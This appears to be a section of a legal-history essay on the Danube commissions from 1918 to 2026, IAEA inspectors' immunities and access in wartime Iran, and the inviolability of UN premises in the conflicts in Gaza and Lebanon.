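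*The Danube Régime and the Belgrade Conference*, by the jurist Josef Kunz (1949), lists powers that few international bodies have had. The Commission made rules that bound individuals directly, heard civil and criminal cases, levied charges and flew its own flag. Its neutral status, held since 1865, may also have been useful in wartime. Ardeleanu told Radio Romania International that the Commission's existence protected Sulina, the port at the river's mouth, in the war of 1877.

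By 1918 the Commission's survival depended on who was winning the war. In May, Germany and Austria-Hungary, briefly victorious in the east, imposed a peace treaty on Romania that abolished the Commission and gave its work to a new body of themselves and the riverside states. Britain, France and their allies protested that changing the earlier treaties required the agreement of all the parties. They won the war that November and used the armistice to force Germany to abandon the change. They then limited the Commission to Britain, France, Italy and Romania, leaving out former members such as Russia and Austria (Kunz noted the similarity to 1948).

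A convention signed in Paris on 23 July 1921, known as the Definitive Statute, confirmed the European Commission's powers on the maritime Danube. Those powers could end only by agreement among all the Commission's members. The convention placed the rest of the navigable river, from Ulm in Germany down to Brăila, under a new International Commission of the Danube. The riverside states sat on this new commission with Britain, France and Italy, but it could only prepare and supervise measures.

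### Twenty years of erosion

Romania resented having a foreign authority on its territory. A dispute over whether the European Commission of the Danube had powers between Galați and Brăila went to the Permanent Court of International Justice (1927) and continued until the two sides reached partial agreements in 1930 and 1933. In 1936 the Romanian foreign minister, Nicolae Titulescu, called the Commission "the most unbelievable anachronism".

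In November 1936 Germany denounced the rules on international rivers in the treaties that had ended the First World War, which gave the Romanians a reason to keep the Commission. George Sofronie, a Romanian legal expert, still thought the Commission an anachronism, but he now wanted the great powers at the mouths of the Danube because of "certain expansionist tendencies" (Ardeleanu).

To keep Romania's support, Britain and France agreed at Sinaia in August 1938 to let it take over the pilots, the navigation inspectorate, the health service and the Commission's property. The Commission would still draft the navigation rules, but Romania would apply them. Germany joined the Commission in March 1939. Its occupation of Austria had already forced the International Commission to leave Vienna.

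The European Commission of the Danube at first kept meeting after war broke out. All five commissioners, from Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Romania, held their ordinary session in October 1939, while the BIS's directors suspended their meetings. The Commission met twice more by May 1940 and extended the river's neutrality.

In June 1940 the Soviet Union annexed Bessarabia from Romania, which made it a riverside state again. In August Germany demanded the end of the International Commission, and a conference in Vienna replaced it with a council under German control. In September the Soviet government asked for a single commission of riverside states, with authority from the sea up to Bratislava, to replace the European Commission too. Soviet, German, Italian and Romanian delegates argued over the lower river in Bucharest from October to December, and again in February 1941. Romania held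 out with German and Italian support, and the talks stopped in March, three months before Germany invaded the Soviet Union. The European Commission still formally existed when the war ended, but the Soviet Union controlled the whole middle and lower Danube (Ardeleanu).

### Seven votes to three

In December 1946 the American, British, French and Soviet foreign ministers agreed to call a conference on a new Danube convention. The 1947 peace treaties with Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania promised free navigation for all countries but did not settle who would manage the river.

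The conference opened in Belgrade on 30 July 1948 with ten voting delegations and Austria as an observer. The United States, Britain and France faced the Soviet Union, Ukraine, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Romania and Yugoslavia. Ukraine was a Soviet republic, so Moscow had two votes. Yugoslavia voted with Moscow even though Stalin had publicly broken with the Yugoslav leader, Tito, a month before the conference.

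The delegates unanimously agreed to decide by simple majority after France withdrew a motion for a two-thirds rule, according to the newspaper report *Russia And Satellites Want Britain, France And Italy Out* (1948). A two-thirds rule would have made no difference as long as the seven voted together, since seven of ten votes is more than two-thirds.

The chief Soviet delegate, Andrei Vyshinsky, declared early on that anything acceptable in the American draft was already in the Soviet one, and that the rest was unacceptable. When the American delegate, Cavendish Cannon, challenged him on 7 August, Vyshinsky said that he might have been mistranslated and had meant only certain articles. In *The Ambassador in Yugoslavia (Cannon) to the Secretary of State* (1948), Cannon took this as a sign that the Soviets did not yet want to provoke a walkout, but he saw no hope of concessions on substance.

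That day the conference voted seven to two, with the United States abstaining, to use the Soviet draft as the basis of its work. It then voted seven to three to close committee meetings to the press unless the committee decided otherwise. By the same margin it rejected two British resolutions that would have referred the validity of the 1921 convention to an international tribunal.

The majority also voted down a Western amendment linking the new commission to the United Nations. It rejected an American plan for a commission of eleven members, including Austria and the three Western powers. The Americans wanted that commission to decide by a two-thirds majority, so the Soviet side's seven votes would have been one short of the eight needed.

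Kunz concluded that "there were no genuine negotiations at all". That accurately describes the Soviet side, which accepted none of the Western amendments, but the Americans were not expecting a deal either. Cannon reported that he had submitted only 11 formal amendments, partly to keep the Soviets from improving their position by conceding details. The three Western governments agreed to stay until the final vote on the main issues and to build a case for rejecting the result.

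On 18 August Vyshinsky chaired 58 votes in 23 minutes, according to Time magazine. Cannon abstained 57 times and voted against the convention as a whole. Britain and France refused to take part in that vote, so the official result was seven to one (Ardeleanu).

### What the convention and protocol changed

Under the Danube Commission's *Convention regarding the regime of navigation on the Danube* (1948), each riverside state has one representative on the new commission, which takes most decisions by majority. The convention opens the river to ships of all nations on equal terms, except for traffic between ports of the same country. It needed only six ratifications, so the seven states could bring it into force without the West, which they did on 11 May 1949.

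The new commission was weaker than the European Commission. It supervised and coordinated, while the member states kept most of the authority over their own stretches of the river. The convention put the two most important stretches under separate administrations. Romania and the Soviet Union ran the one between Brăila and the sea, and Romania and Yugoslavia ran the one at the Iron Gates gorge.

The supplementary protocol dealt with the old regime in five short paragraphs. It stated that the 1921 convention and the other instruments behind that regime were no longer in force. It transferred all the European Commission's property to the Soviet-Romanian administration and cancelled the commission's debts to Britain, France, Russia and other states. It gave the new commission the International Commission's remaining property, except for assets at the Iron Gates, and cancelled the International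 Commission's obligations too.

Of the seven states that disposed of the European Commission's property, only Romania had belonged to the commission between the wars. The convention made the new commission's buildings and archives inviolable and gave its members diplomatic immunity. Similar protections had not helped the European Commission, because the seven states agreed among themselves that it had ceased to exist, which required no raid or lawsuit.

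### Whose consent did the change need?

Sir Charles Peake, the British delegate, argued that nobody could alter the 1921 convention without the consent of all its signatories, according to the newspaper report *British Delegate Denies Soviet Charges* (1948). Kunz agreed and called the protocol's treatment of the convention a "flagrant violation" of international law.

But the Western governments had damaged their own case. The 1921 convention entitled every signatory to an invitation to any conference that revised it, but in 1946 Britain and France had agreed to a guest list that left out Belgium, Greece and Italy. They also accepted that excluding the Soviet Union in 1921 had been a serious mistake. The United States was defending a convention it had never joined, and it had declined to send a delegate to the conference that drafted it.

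Vyshinsky made good use of the 1946 decision in a 40-minute speech against the British resolutions. He argued that the foreign ministers had agreed on a new convention without mentioning the old one, so the conference had no reason to wait for a court to rule on an "already dead treaty". He also drew arguments from the old convention's text and its history since 1921 (Cannon). His claim that events had ended the treaty resembles the doctrine of changed circumstances, though Cannon's summary does not record him naming it.

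The Soviet side also relied on the rights of riverside states, under the slogan "The Danube for the Danubians". Its diplomats read the principles of the 1815 Congress of Vienna as reserving seats on river commissions to the states along the river.

The argument from the 1946 decision was awkward for Britain and France, but the decision could not bind Belgium, Greece or Italy, which had not taken part in it. The riverside argument supported negotiating a new treaty, but it did not entitle some of the parties to end the old one alone. Vyshinsky avoided a test of either argument by rejecting the International Court of Justice, saying that its judges could not be impartial and that "law is the instrument of politics" (Time). British officials hinted that they might still insist on a ruling, according to the newspaper report *Hague Court Ruling* (1948), but the court cannot hear a case against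 a state that has not accepted its jurisdiction.

### Who held the river and who held the gold

In 1918 the Western allies had made almost the same objection to the treaty imposed on Romania, and it prevailed because they defeated Germany six months later. In 1948 they had no comparable leverage on the lower river. Soviet-controlled shipping companies in Hungary, Romania and Yugoslavia had taken over most of the useful ports and docks. These companies were also the local agencies with which, under the convention, a foreign ship needed an agreement before it could use cranes or warehouses. A Western ship could therefore be entitled to sail to Budapest but have no practical way to unload there (Kunz).

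The Western powers used their own control upstream in the same way. The United States refused to recognize the new commission's authority in its occupation zones in Germany and Austria, and no traffic crossed the line between the American and Soviet zones in Austria. In parallel notes of November 1949, the three Western powers denied that the 1948 convention had any valid international effect. In its note, published by the State Department as *The Secretary of State to the Chargé of the Soviet Union (Bazykin)* (1949), the United States maintained that the 1921 convention was still in force for the entire river.

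Britain and France also re-established the European Commission in exile in Rome, with Italian and Greek representatives. They seized its gold in Western banks, which the protocol had assigned to the Soviet-Romanian administration. The *Agreement relating to the transfer and distribution of the assets* (1977) divided what was left. The Commission itself signed the agreement, despite its supposed abolition in 1948. The assets listed were about 152 kg of gold at the BIS, the Bank of France and the Bank of Italy, and some British Treasury bonds. Romania received part of the gold, and Britain, France and Italy shared the rest.

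Physical control thus decided who got the property on both sides of the Iron Curtain. But the new commission was not fair even to its own members, since Moscow kept Yugoslavia out of its management during the quarrel between Stalin and Tito. Nor was it useful to everyone, as trade with the West recovered only slowly. The commission moved from Galați to Budapest in 1954, West Germany and Austria began sending experts in 1957, and Austria joined in 1960 (Ardeleanu).

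### Russia's removal from the Danube Commission

Russia took over the Soviet seat after 1991, although it does not border the Danube. Ukraine objected from the early 1990s, but the other members did not support it, according to Interfax-Ukraine.

They changed their minds after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. According to a Danube Commission (2022) press release, on 17 March 2022 they rejected the credentials of all Russian representatives and excluded them from meetings until Ukraine's peace and territorial integrity were restored. They also questioned whether a state with no bank on the river could remain a party to the convention, so Vyshinsky's riverside principle now counted against Moscow.

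The convention has no procedure for expelling a member. On 14 December 2023 the ten other riverside states urged Russia to withdraw by 29 February 2024, citing its attacks on the lower Danube, and said that otherwise they would no longer consider themselves bound by the convention in their relations with Russia (Danube Commission (2023) press release). Russia did not withdraw, and the decision took effect on 1 March. Ukraine's foreign minister announced that Russia had been expelled, but the ten states had worded their decision more carefully, leaving the convention in force among themselves. Their approach resembles the general rule that lets states respond to another party's serious breach of a treaty.

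The members have a stronger legal position than the seven had in 1948. The convention reserves seats for Danubian states, which it defines as states on the river's banks, and Russia is not one. Russia could reply that the others had accepted it as a member for three decades. It is also unclear how completely the members regard the relationship as over. In December 2025, the Danube Commission (2025) put Russia's accumulated debts at €408,510.85 for the period from 2018 to 1 December 2025, which extends well past the date when the members stopped considering themselves bound.

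The same session condemned Russia's military actions and set up a register of the damage they caused on the lower Danube. In July 2026 the commission stopped using Russian in its documents and internal work, leaving English and German as its working languages, according to USM's *The Danube Commission has completely abandoned the Russian language* (2026). The 1948 convention names Russian and French as the official languages. A committee has been preparing a revision of the convention, but on 11 June 2026 the Danube Commission (2026) heard a proposal to suspend the committee's work.

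## What happens to nuclear inspectors when the inspected state is at war?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors measure and sample uranium and plutonium, and leave seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. The law protects them fairly well against arrest, but it cannot get them into a site if the government refuses to admit them. Since June 2025 this problem has been most serious in Iran, where Israel and the United States bombed plants under IAEA safeguards and Iran then refused to let the inspectors back in.

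### Protected inspectors, negotiable access

The *Agreement on the Privileges and Immunities of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1959) largely repeats the 1946 Convention's protections for property, archives and money. It gives inspectors more protection than it gives ordinary officials. While inspectors are on a mission or travelling to or from one, the authorities may not arrest or detain them, seize their baggage or read their papers, and the inspectors may report to Vienna in code or by sealed bag. A state may not order agency officials to leave because of their official work. It may expel an official for misconduct outside official duties, but only with its foreign minister's approval and after consulting the agency's Director General.

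Iran promised inspectors the same protections in its safeguards agreement, published as the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement between Iran and the Agency* (1974). Iran can denounce the 1959 agreement with a year's notice, but the safeguards agreement would still bind it to those protections.

Access depends much more on the state, because the agency cannot exercise its right to inspect without the government's cooperation. Iran must approve each inspector by name and can object to one at any time, in which case the agency must propose someone else. Iran also issues the visas, receives advance notice of most visits and may send escorts. If repeated refusals block inspections, the Director General can take the matter to the agency's 35-member Board of Governors.

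The immunities do not protect the nuclear plants either, because the plants belong to the state. But resolutions of the agency's General Conference describe any armed attack on a peaceful nuclear facility as a violation of the UN Charter, international law and the agency's Statute. In 1981 the UN Security Council condemned Israel's bombing of Osirak, an Iraqi reactor, and Iran cited that precedent in 2025, according to BASIC's *Echoes of the Past*.

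### What safeguards agreements say about war

The standard safeguards agreement has no clause on armed conflict. Iran's agreement stays in force as long as Iran belongs to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). A state can leave the NPT on three months' notice if extraordinary events endanger its supreme interests. A war might therefore justify leaving the treaty, but the safeguards agreement does not let a government suspend inspections on its own.

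The most relevant provision, Article 76(d), applies if Iran concludes that "unusual circumstances" require extended limits on access. Iran and the agency must then promptly make arrangements that still allow the agency to do its job, and the Director General must report each arrangement to the Board. Article 68 requires a special report when nuclear material may have been lost. Either side can ask for consultations about how the agreement applies. Most disputes can go to three arbitrators for a binding decision, but a Board finding that the agency cannot rule out diversion is exempt from arbitration.

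The agreement thus allows for reduced access in a crisis, but both sides have to work out the terms.

### Earlier cases

| Case | Threat to the inspectors | What the agency lost |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | Four days' confinement in a car park | Some seized documents |
| Iraq, 1998 and 2003 | Imminent air attack | Its presence in the country |
| North Korea, 2002 and 2009 | Orders to leave | All access to the nuclear programme |
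| Zaporizhzhia, since 2022 | Shelling, drones and blocked routes | Free movement to and within the plant |
| Iran, since 2025 | Bombing of the sites they inspected | Access to the enrichment plants and track of the uranium |

Iraq committed the clearest breach of inspectors' immunities in 1991. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to accept inspections by the IAEA and a new UN commission, UNSCOM. In September 1991 a team led by David Kay found records in Baghdad of a secret nuclear weapons programme. Iraqi officials took one set of documents from the team by force and returned only some of them. The next day the inspectors refused to give up a second set, and Iraqi guards kept 44 inspectors in a car park for four days. The inspectors slept in their vehicles and gave interviews by satellite telephone. Iraq let them leave with the papers after the Security Council intervened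 and the two sides agreed to make an inventory. The inspectors had a strong legal position, but they also had the backing of a Council that had recently authorized a war against Iraq.

Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and again in March 2003, both times on Washington's advice, because the United States was about to attack. After the 1998 bombing, Iraq did not readmit inspectors with the wider powers granted by the Security Council until November 2002. From 2000, however, the IAEA made brief annual visits to check declared uranium under the ordinary safeguards agreement. After the 2003 invasion, looters entered the storage site at Tuwaitha before the IAEA could return. The occupying powers then allowed the IAEA only a limited check, in which it accounted for most of the uranium.

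Iraq's experience also gave other governments a reason to distrust inspectors. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's work as cover for eavesdropping on the Iraqi military. The reports concerned UNSCOM rather than the IAEA, but a government under attack may not distinguish between the two.

North Korea has expelled inspectors twice, both times when it was not fighting a war, though it had never signed a peace treaty after the Korean War. In December 2002, during a dispute with the United States, it removed the agency's seals, disabled its cameras and ordered its inspectors out. They left on 31 December, and ten days later the government announced its withdrawal from the NPT. Inspectors returned in 2007 under a diplomatic deal. In April 2009, after the Security Council condemned a rocket launch, North Korea expelled them again and tested a nuclear device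 the following month. The inspectors went home unharmed both times, but since 2009 the agency has had to follow the programme largely through satellite images.

Russian troops seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in March 2022, and the agency has kept staff there since that September, mainly to report on nuclear safety. The agency's safeguards agreement is with Ukraine, but the plant's Russian-controlled management decides which rooms the staff may enter and has at times kept them out of the turbine halls. Each change of team requires both armies to hold their fire along the route. A drone badly damaged an agency vehicle during a rotation in December 2024, though nobody was hurt. After fighting prevented another rotation in February 2025, the next team travelled through Russian-held territory. Ukraine regarded this route as a violation of its sovereignty.

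The mission has probably lasted because both sides have some use for it. Ukraine wants outside witnesses, Russia wants to look like a responsible operator, and neither wants the blame for a nuclear accident. Iran, by contrast, fears that inspections would help the states that bombed it.

### Iran from the June 2025 strikes to the end of the Cairo agreement

On 12 June 2025, the agency's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement for failing since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities. Israel attacked Iran the next day. Inspectors had been due that day to visit a new enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had just declared, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). They cancelled the visit, and the agency stopped all verification in the country.

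The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June 2025, and the fighting ended two days later. The last inspectors, who had stayed in Tehran throughout the war, left on 4 July. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (IAEA, 4 June 2026) lists seven damaged facilities that had contained nuclear material, including the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz.

By then Iran's president had signed a law, on 2 July, suspending cooperation with the agency. It barred inspectors from nuclear sites unless the Supreme National Security Council approved (NEI Magazine). Rafael Grossi, the agency's Director General, answered that the law might create obligations within Iran but "cannot do so for the IAEA" (Iran International).

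Grossi and the Iranian foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed a compromise in Cairo on 9 September. It set out procedures for inspections and notifications at all of Iran's declared facilities, including the bombed ones. Iran would follow the procedures in its new law to report on the attacked sites and the material in them, which would then allow inspections (NEI Magazine). The agency regarded these steps as consistent with the safeguards agreement. They look much like the arrangements Article 76(d) calls for, but the two sides set no date for the inspectors' return.

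Later that month, the UN restored sanctions it had lifted under a 2015 nuclear deal, after Britain, France and Germany triggered the procedure for doing so. Iranian officials declared the Cairo agreement void, and by mid-November Iran had taken no steps to carry it out, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. On 20 November the Board asked Grossi to report regularly on Iran's uranium, and Iran formally terminated the agreement the same day. The compromise appears to have failed because of sanctions and diplomatic pressure, not because the inspectors could not work safely.

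### The events of 2026

After the 2025 war, Iran let inspectors into some undamaged facilities but none of the bombed ones, according to the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2026). In February 2026 the IAEA reported that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The IAEA asked to inspect the tunnels, and Iran replied that the site had suffered "illegal military attacks" and that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable".

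On 28 February, two days after Grossi attended indirect talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva, American and Israeli forces attacked Iran again, and the agency stopped its work for a second time. Iran reported attacks on the Natanz site and near the Bushehr nuclear power plant, where satellite images showed a damaged structure about 350 metres from the reactor. Inspectors returned to Bushehr from 1 to 3 June (IAEA).

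A wider return of inspectors briefly seemed possible when the US Vice President, JD Vance, announced on 22 June that Iran would readmit them. The next day, Iran's foreign ministry said it had no plans to let them into the damaged sites (AFP's *Iran Bars UN Nuclear Inspectors From Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026)). Iran says the United States broke a memorandum signed in Islamabad that month and resumed its attacks about three weeks later. In July, Iranian leaders reaffirmed the ban on visits to bombed facilities.

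In November Iran told the agency that talks about inspections could not proceed while the US president was publicly threatening further attacks, and promised to resume full safeguards once conditions allowed. The agency urged "technical and gradual measures" and said its inspectors could return at short notice (Associated Press). On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and told the Board that no technical obstacle prevented access (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Ten days later Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, ruled out inspections while Iran was under threat or the agency refused to condemn the strikes (Press TV 2026, *Iran's nuclear chief*). Grossi has repeatedly said that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities, but Iran wants the agency to condemn these attacks specifically.

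### Does the war excuse Iran from inspections?

Iran's fullest legal case comes from its ambassador to the agency, Najafi (2026), in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*. He argued that the attacks had made safe access impossible and had fundamentally changed the circumstances, and that either ground justified suspension. He said Iran had not suspended its obligations but was unable to perform them. He also said the agency had stopped first, by withdrawing its inspectors "unilaterally".

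The agency replies that Iran cannot suspend the safeguards agreement "under any circumstances". It acknowledges that the attacks created an unprecedented situation, but considers this a reason to agree on how to inspect rather than to stop inspecting.

The agency's statement is probably too absolute, since Iran can invoke both grounds even though the agreement does not mention them. Inspectors could not safely have entered Fordow while aircraft were bombing it, and Iran's decisions about access did not cause that danger. But impossibility excuses a state only from what it cannot do. It hardly explains why Iran has not told the agency what it knows about the condition of its plants and uranium, since a written report does not require anyone to enter a tunnel. Iran can argue that such a report would help its enemies, but that is a security objection and does not show that reporting is impossible.

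Iran's conduct at undamaged sites also weakens its case. The agency counts 13 declared facilities that the June 2025 attacks did not affect. Since the second war began, inspectors have visited only Bushehr, which accounts for three of the 13 and was close to a strike in 2026. Eslami still said that inspections were continuing normally at sites that had not been attacked (NEI Magazine). Inspectors worked at Bushehr in June and again in September, so the general danger of war does not by itself explain their absence from a small research reactor in Tehran.

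The argument that the agency stopped first is even weaker. The agency withdrew its inspectors for safety reasons, which does not show that they gave up their right to return. Iran also agreed to the halt in field work, according to the IAEA's September 2025 report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*.

### The proposal for a wartime protocol

Iran's second argument is that the existing rules are incomplete. Behrouz Kamalvandi, a spokesman for its atomic energy organization, said the safeguards agreement was written for "normal conditions, not wartime situations" (Iran Daily's *IAEA Safeguards Agreement fails to address post-war conditions*). Eslami wants a protocol for inspecting sites after a military attack, and in August 2026 he repeated that the agency could not enter them without one (Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new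 protocol established* (2026)).

Eslami's main concern is battle damage assessment, in which an attacker finds out what its bombs destroyed and what it might need to hit again. He says this is the only reason for the pressure to inspect. Iran also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme.

Iran's fear that information given to the agency could help an attacker is reasonable. The safeguards agreement forbids the agency from passing what it learns to any state, but allows it to give necessary details to its Board, where the United States has a seat. In November 2025 the Board asked for reports on the locations, quantities and enrichment levels of Iran's uranium. Full reports would show the United States, which had bombed Iran, where the surviving uranium was.

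Articles 20 to 22 provide for consultation, discussion by the Board and arbitration. Kamalvandi claimed that they allow amendments in exceptional circumstances, but amendments come under Article 24 and need the consent of both sides. The consultation procedure would still be a suitable way to discuss wartime rules. Soldier of the Pen's *Safeguards in wartime situation* (2025), a blog post on the dispute, proposes that inspections continue with special measures to keep their results and the location of nuclear material confidential. It suggests that the agency's staff and outside experts study the question for the Board.

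A protocol could usefully settle who checks a damaged tunnel for unexploded bombs, and how much detail the Board receives while a member is threatening to attack. It would be harmful if it let the inspected state keep inspectors out until that state judged the war to be over, because a government that wanted to hide material would then have a strong reason to prolong the emergency. Iran has also weakened its demand by abandoning the Cairo agreement, which already contained procedures for the bombed sites, though Iran can fairly reply that those procedures were not written for a second war.

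### What the agency can no longer verify

The agency's last full estimate of Iran's enriched uranium is for 13 June 2025, the day of the first attacks. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form that most easily sustains a nuclear chain reaction. Power reactors typically use uranium enriched to less than 5 per cent, while weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90 per cent. The first four rows of the table cover uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges process as a gas.

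| Enriched uranium in Iran, 13 June 2025 | kg |
|---|---:|
| Up to 2% | 2,391.1 |
| Up to 5% | 6,024.4 |
| Up to 20% | 184.1 |
| Up to 60% | 440.9 |
| Other chemical forms | 834.4 |
| **Total** | **9,874.9** |

Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of Iran's 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent and estimated the rest from earlier operating records (IAEA). Grossi has said this stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to make them, which does not mean Iran has any. Under the agency's guidelines, inspectors should check such material every month.

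The agency now cannot say how much enriched uranium Iran has, what form it is in or where it is. It has lost what it calls continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record of measurements, seals and camera footage that shows nobody has moved or replaced the material. To restore that record, inspectors would have to find the uranium and measure it again. Some of it may lie under rubble. Safeguards can end on material that is practically irrecoverable, but under Iran's agreement the agency must determine this, which would be difficult without visiting the site.

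Najafi blamed the loss of continuity entirely on the war. That is largely fair for the uranium stockpile, but the agency has had no access to Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021, more than four years before the first strike. The agency therefore cannot say how many centrifuges Iran has or whether Iran is making more.

The agency does not know exactly where the new plant at Isfahan is or whether it contains nuclear material. By November 2026, the agency was "increasingly concerned" about the plant (Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026)). Iran has said that the plant also came under attack, but the agency cannot confirm this.

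Grossi has said that the highly enriched uranium is still where it was during the 2025 war, and that there is no solid evidence that Iran is rebuilding its facilities. He is judging from a distance, without inspection results. Chatham House's *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025) points out that without inspectors, governments have to negotiate from their own intelligence estimates, with no agreed facts. Any decision to bomb Iran again would have to rely on the same estimates.

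## Are United Nations premises inviolable in combat?

The IAEA could stop its inspections in Iran when the bombing began, but UN relief agencies usually have to keep working in wartime because civilians come to their schools and clinics for food, treatment and shelter. The UN maintains that an army may never attack these buildings, or enter them without its consent. Some military lawyers disagree. Fighting has damaged UN sites in every major war in Gaza since 2008.

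### Two rules for one building

Section 3 of the 1946 Convention binds the states that joined it to treat UN premises as inviolable, with no exception for military need. In *41st Annual Seminar for Diplomats on International Humanitarian Law*, de Serpa Soares (2024), then the UN's chief lawyer, explained that in a war a state's forces may not enter, target, hit or damage UN premises, and that the host must also take appropriate measures to keep armed groups out.

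The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, also protects a UN school, but as a civilian object, like any other school. This law binds armed groups as well as states. The school loses this protection if its use, purpose, location or nature makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying or capturing it would offer a definite military advantage. It is then a military objective. Even then, the attacker must take all feasible precautions to spare civilians, and must not attack if the expected harm to them would be excessive compared with the military gain.

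Suppose fighters store rockets in a UN school that is empty for the summer holidays. Under the law of war, the school has probably become a military objective, and the opposing army may bomb it if the neighbours are not at excessive risk. Under section 3, however, a member state's army may not bomb the school. It may not even send soldiers in to remove the rockets unless the UN agrees.

If several hundred families are sleeping in the school, the law of war is more likely to prohibit the strike, as section 3 does, because so many deaths could easily outweigh the value of destroying a few rockets. The two rules differ again if a strike on a rocket launcher across the street brings down one of the school's walls. The law of war permits such damage if it is proportionate, but section 3 does not.

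During the 2014 war in Gaza, weapons and ammunition were found in three undamaged premises of UNRWA, the UN's relief agency for Palestine refugees. Armed groups also reportedly fired from UNRWA facilities, and a UN inquiry partly confirmed these reports, according to the Lieber Institute's *Damage to UN Premises in Armed Conflict*.

### Does the law of war override inviolability?

When two rules cover the same facts, lawyers often apply the more specific one, a principle known as *lex specialis*. Some scholars argue that the law of war is more specific to combat and therefore displaces section 3. De Serpa Soares argued that the Convention is more specific because it singles out UN premises from other civilian objects. He added that embassies stay inviolable in wartime, that no state practice supports suspending the UN's protection, and that members' duties under the UN Charter prevail over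 their duties under other treaties.

Mageste Castelar Campos (2026), in *The inviolability of the United Nations in armed conflicts*, takes a third position, that neither inviolability nor the law of war displaces the other. Inviolability protects the UN's independence, while the law of war limits the suffering that fighting causes, so a single strike can comply with one and breach the other. This view is the most convincing because the law of war permits an attack on a military objective but does not require it, so an army can obey both laws by holding its fire.

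The International Court of Justice supported the UN's position in October 2025, holding in *Obligations of Israel in Relation to the Presence and Activities* that states must respect the inviolability of UN premises during armed conflict too. UNRWA's schools and clinics count as UN premises if their work is part of the agency's mandate. If the UN loses control of a building in the fighting, it decides whether the building is still UN premises, and states may set that decision aside only for "the most compelling reasons".

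The Court said that military damage to UN premises "may amount" to a violation, but it did not specify when it does or what a compelling reason would be. Kunyang Li criticizes both omissions in Völkerrechtsblog's *The UN in the Line of Fire* (2026). Li thinks the Court could have been firmer, because the vast majority of states' written submissions rejected any military exception and none supported one. That somewhat overstates the agreement, since Li lists 18 such submissions, while 45 participants filed statements and two argued that security concerns could justify limits on the UN's immunities.

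The more practical objection is that absolute protection may be unworkable in battle. The legal scholars Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen, quoted by Mageste Castelar Campos, doubt that immunity can be compatible with military needs and still add anything to the law of war. A commander under fire from a school cannot realistically wait for UN headquarters to give permission to shoot back. Li proposes a UN office that could quickly advise the Secretary-General on waiving a building's protection. Shraga (2015), in *UN Premises as "Cities of Refuge"*, suggested instead that Israel and the UN agree on special protection for UN premises, similar to that of hospitals.

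The UN's own position is also not absolute. De Serpa Soares accepted that the general law of state responsibility might excuse an attack in some circumstances. He did not say which, but self-defence is an obvious candidate.

### Lebanon and Gaza before 2023

On 18 April 1996, Israeli shells hit a UN base at Qana in southern Lebanon, killing more than 100 of the roughly 800 civilians sheltering there. The base belonged to a Fijian battalion of UNIFIL, the UN peacekeeping force in Lebanon. Israel said it had been firing at Hezbollah fighters nearby and hit the base by mistake. A UN military investigation confirmed that Hezbollah had fired from close to the base, but thought it unlikely that gross technical or procedural errors explained the shelling. The General Assembly told Israel to pay more than $1 million for the damage to the base. Israel did not pay, and the Assembly repeated the demand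 for years.

The UN had more success after the Gaza war of December 2008 and January 2009, when a board of inquiry examined nine incidents. McCarthy and Pilkington reported in the Guardian that the board held Israel responsible for seven and Palestinian militants, probably from Hamas, for one, and could not determine who was responsible for the ninth. They put the total damage to UN premises at more than $11 million. The board wrote that inviolability "cannot be overridden by demands of military expediency" (de Serpa Soares).

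Israel called the board's report "tendentious" and "patently biased", and said its own inquiries had proved that its forces did not intentionally fire at UN sites (Jewish Virtual Library's *UN Board of Inquiry Report on Operation Cast Lead*). That finding is compatible with the board's, because an army can breach inviolability without intending to hit a UN building. In January 2010 Israel paid the UN $10.5 million, which settled the financial claims but not the legal dispute.

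The Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, declined to order the wider inquiry the board had recommended. In the letter accompanying the board's findings (United Nations, 2009), he praised the cooperation of Israel's liaison office as crucial to delivering basic aid. The UN may have had a practical reason not to press its complaint further, since it needed the same government to let its lorries into Gaza.

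The United Nations' *UN Board of Inquiry on Gaza* (2015) records that a second board examined ten incidents from the 2014 war. In seven of them, Israeli attacks hit UNRWA schools, and the other three concerned weapons in UNRWA premises. This time the board did not describe any incident as a breach of inviolability. Ban restated the principle himself when he sent the findings to the Security Council.

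Israeli forces came into conflict with UNIFIL again in October 2024, during a war with Hezbollah. Their fire hit UNIFIL's headquarters and wounded peacekeepers, and their tanks broke through the gate of another post. Israel said Hezbollah was operating close to UN positions and urged the peacekeepers to move back, but they stayed.

### Gaza from October 2023

On 7 October 2023, Hamas and other armed groups attacked Israel, killing more than 1,200 people and abducting 251. Israel's military campaign in Gaza then did far more damage to the UN than any earlier war there. The International Court of Justice cites these UN counts:

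| Harm in the Gaza war | Number | Counted up to |
|---|---:|---|
| UN personnel killed | 366 | 20 August 2025 |
| of whom UNRWA staff | 360 | 20 August 2025 |
| Incidents affecting UNRWA premises and people in them | 907 | Early September 2025 |
| UNRWA installations affected | 312 | Early September 2025 |
| People killed while sheltering in UNRWA buildings | At least 845 | Early September 2025 |
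| People injured while sheltering there | 2,554 | Early September 2025 |

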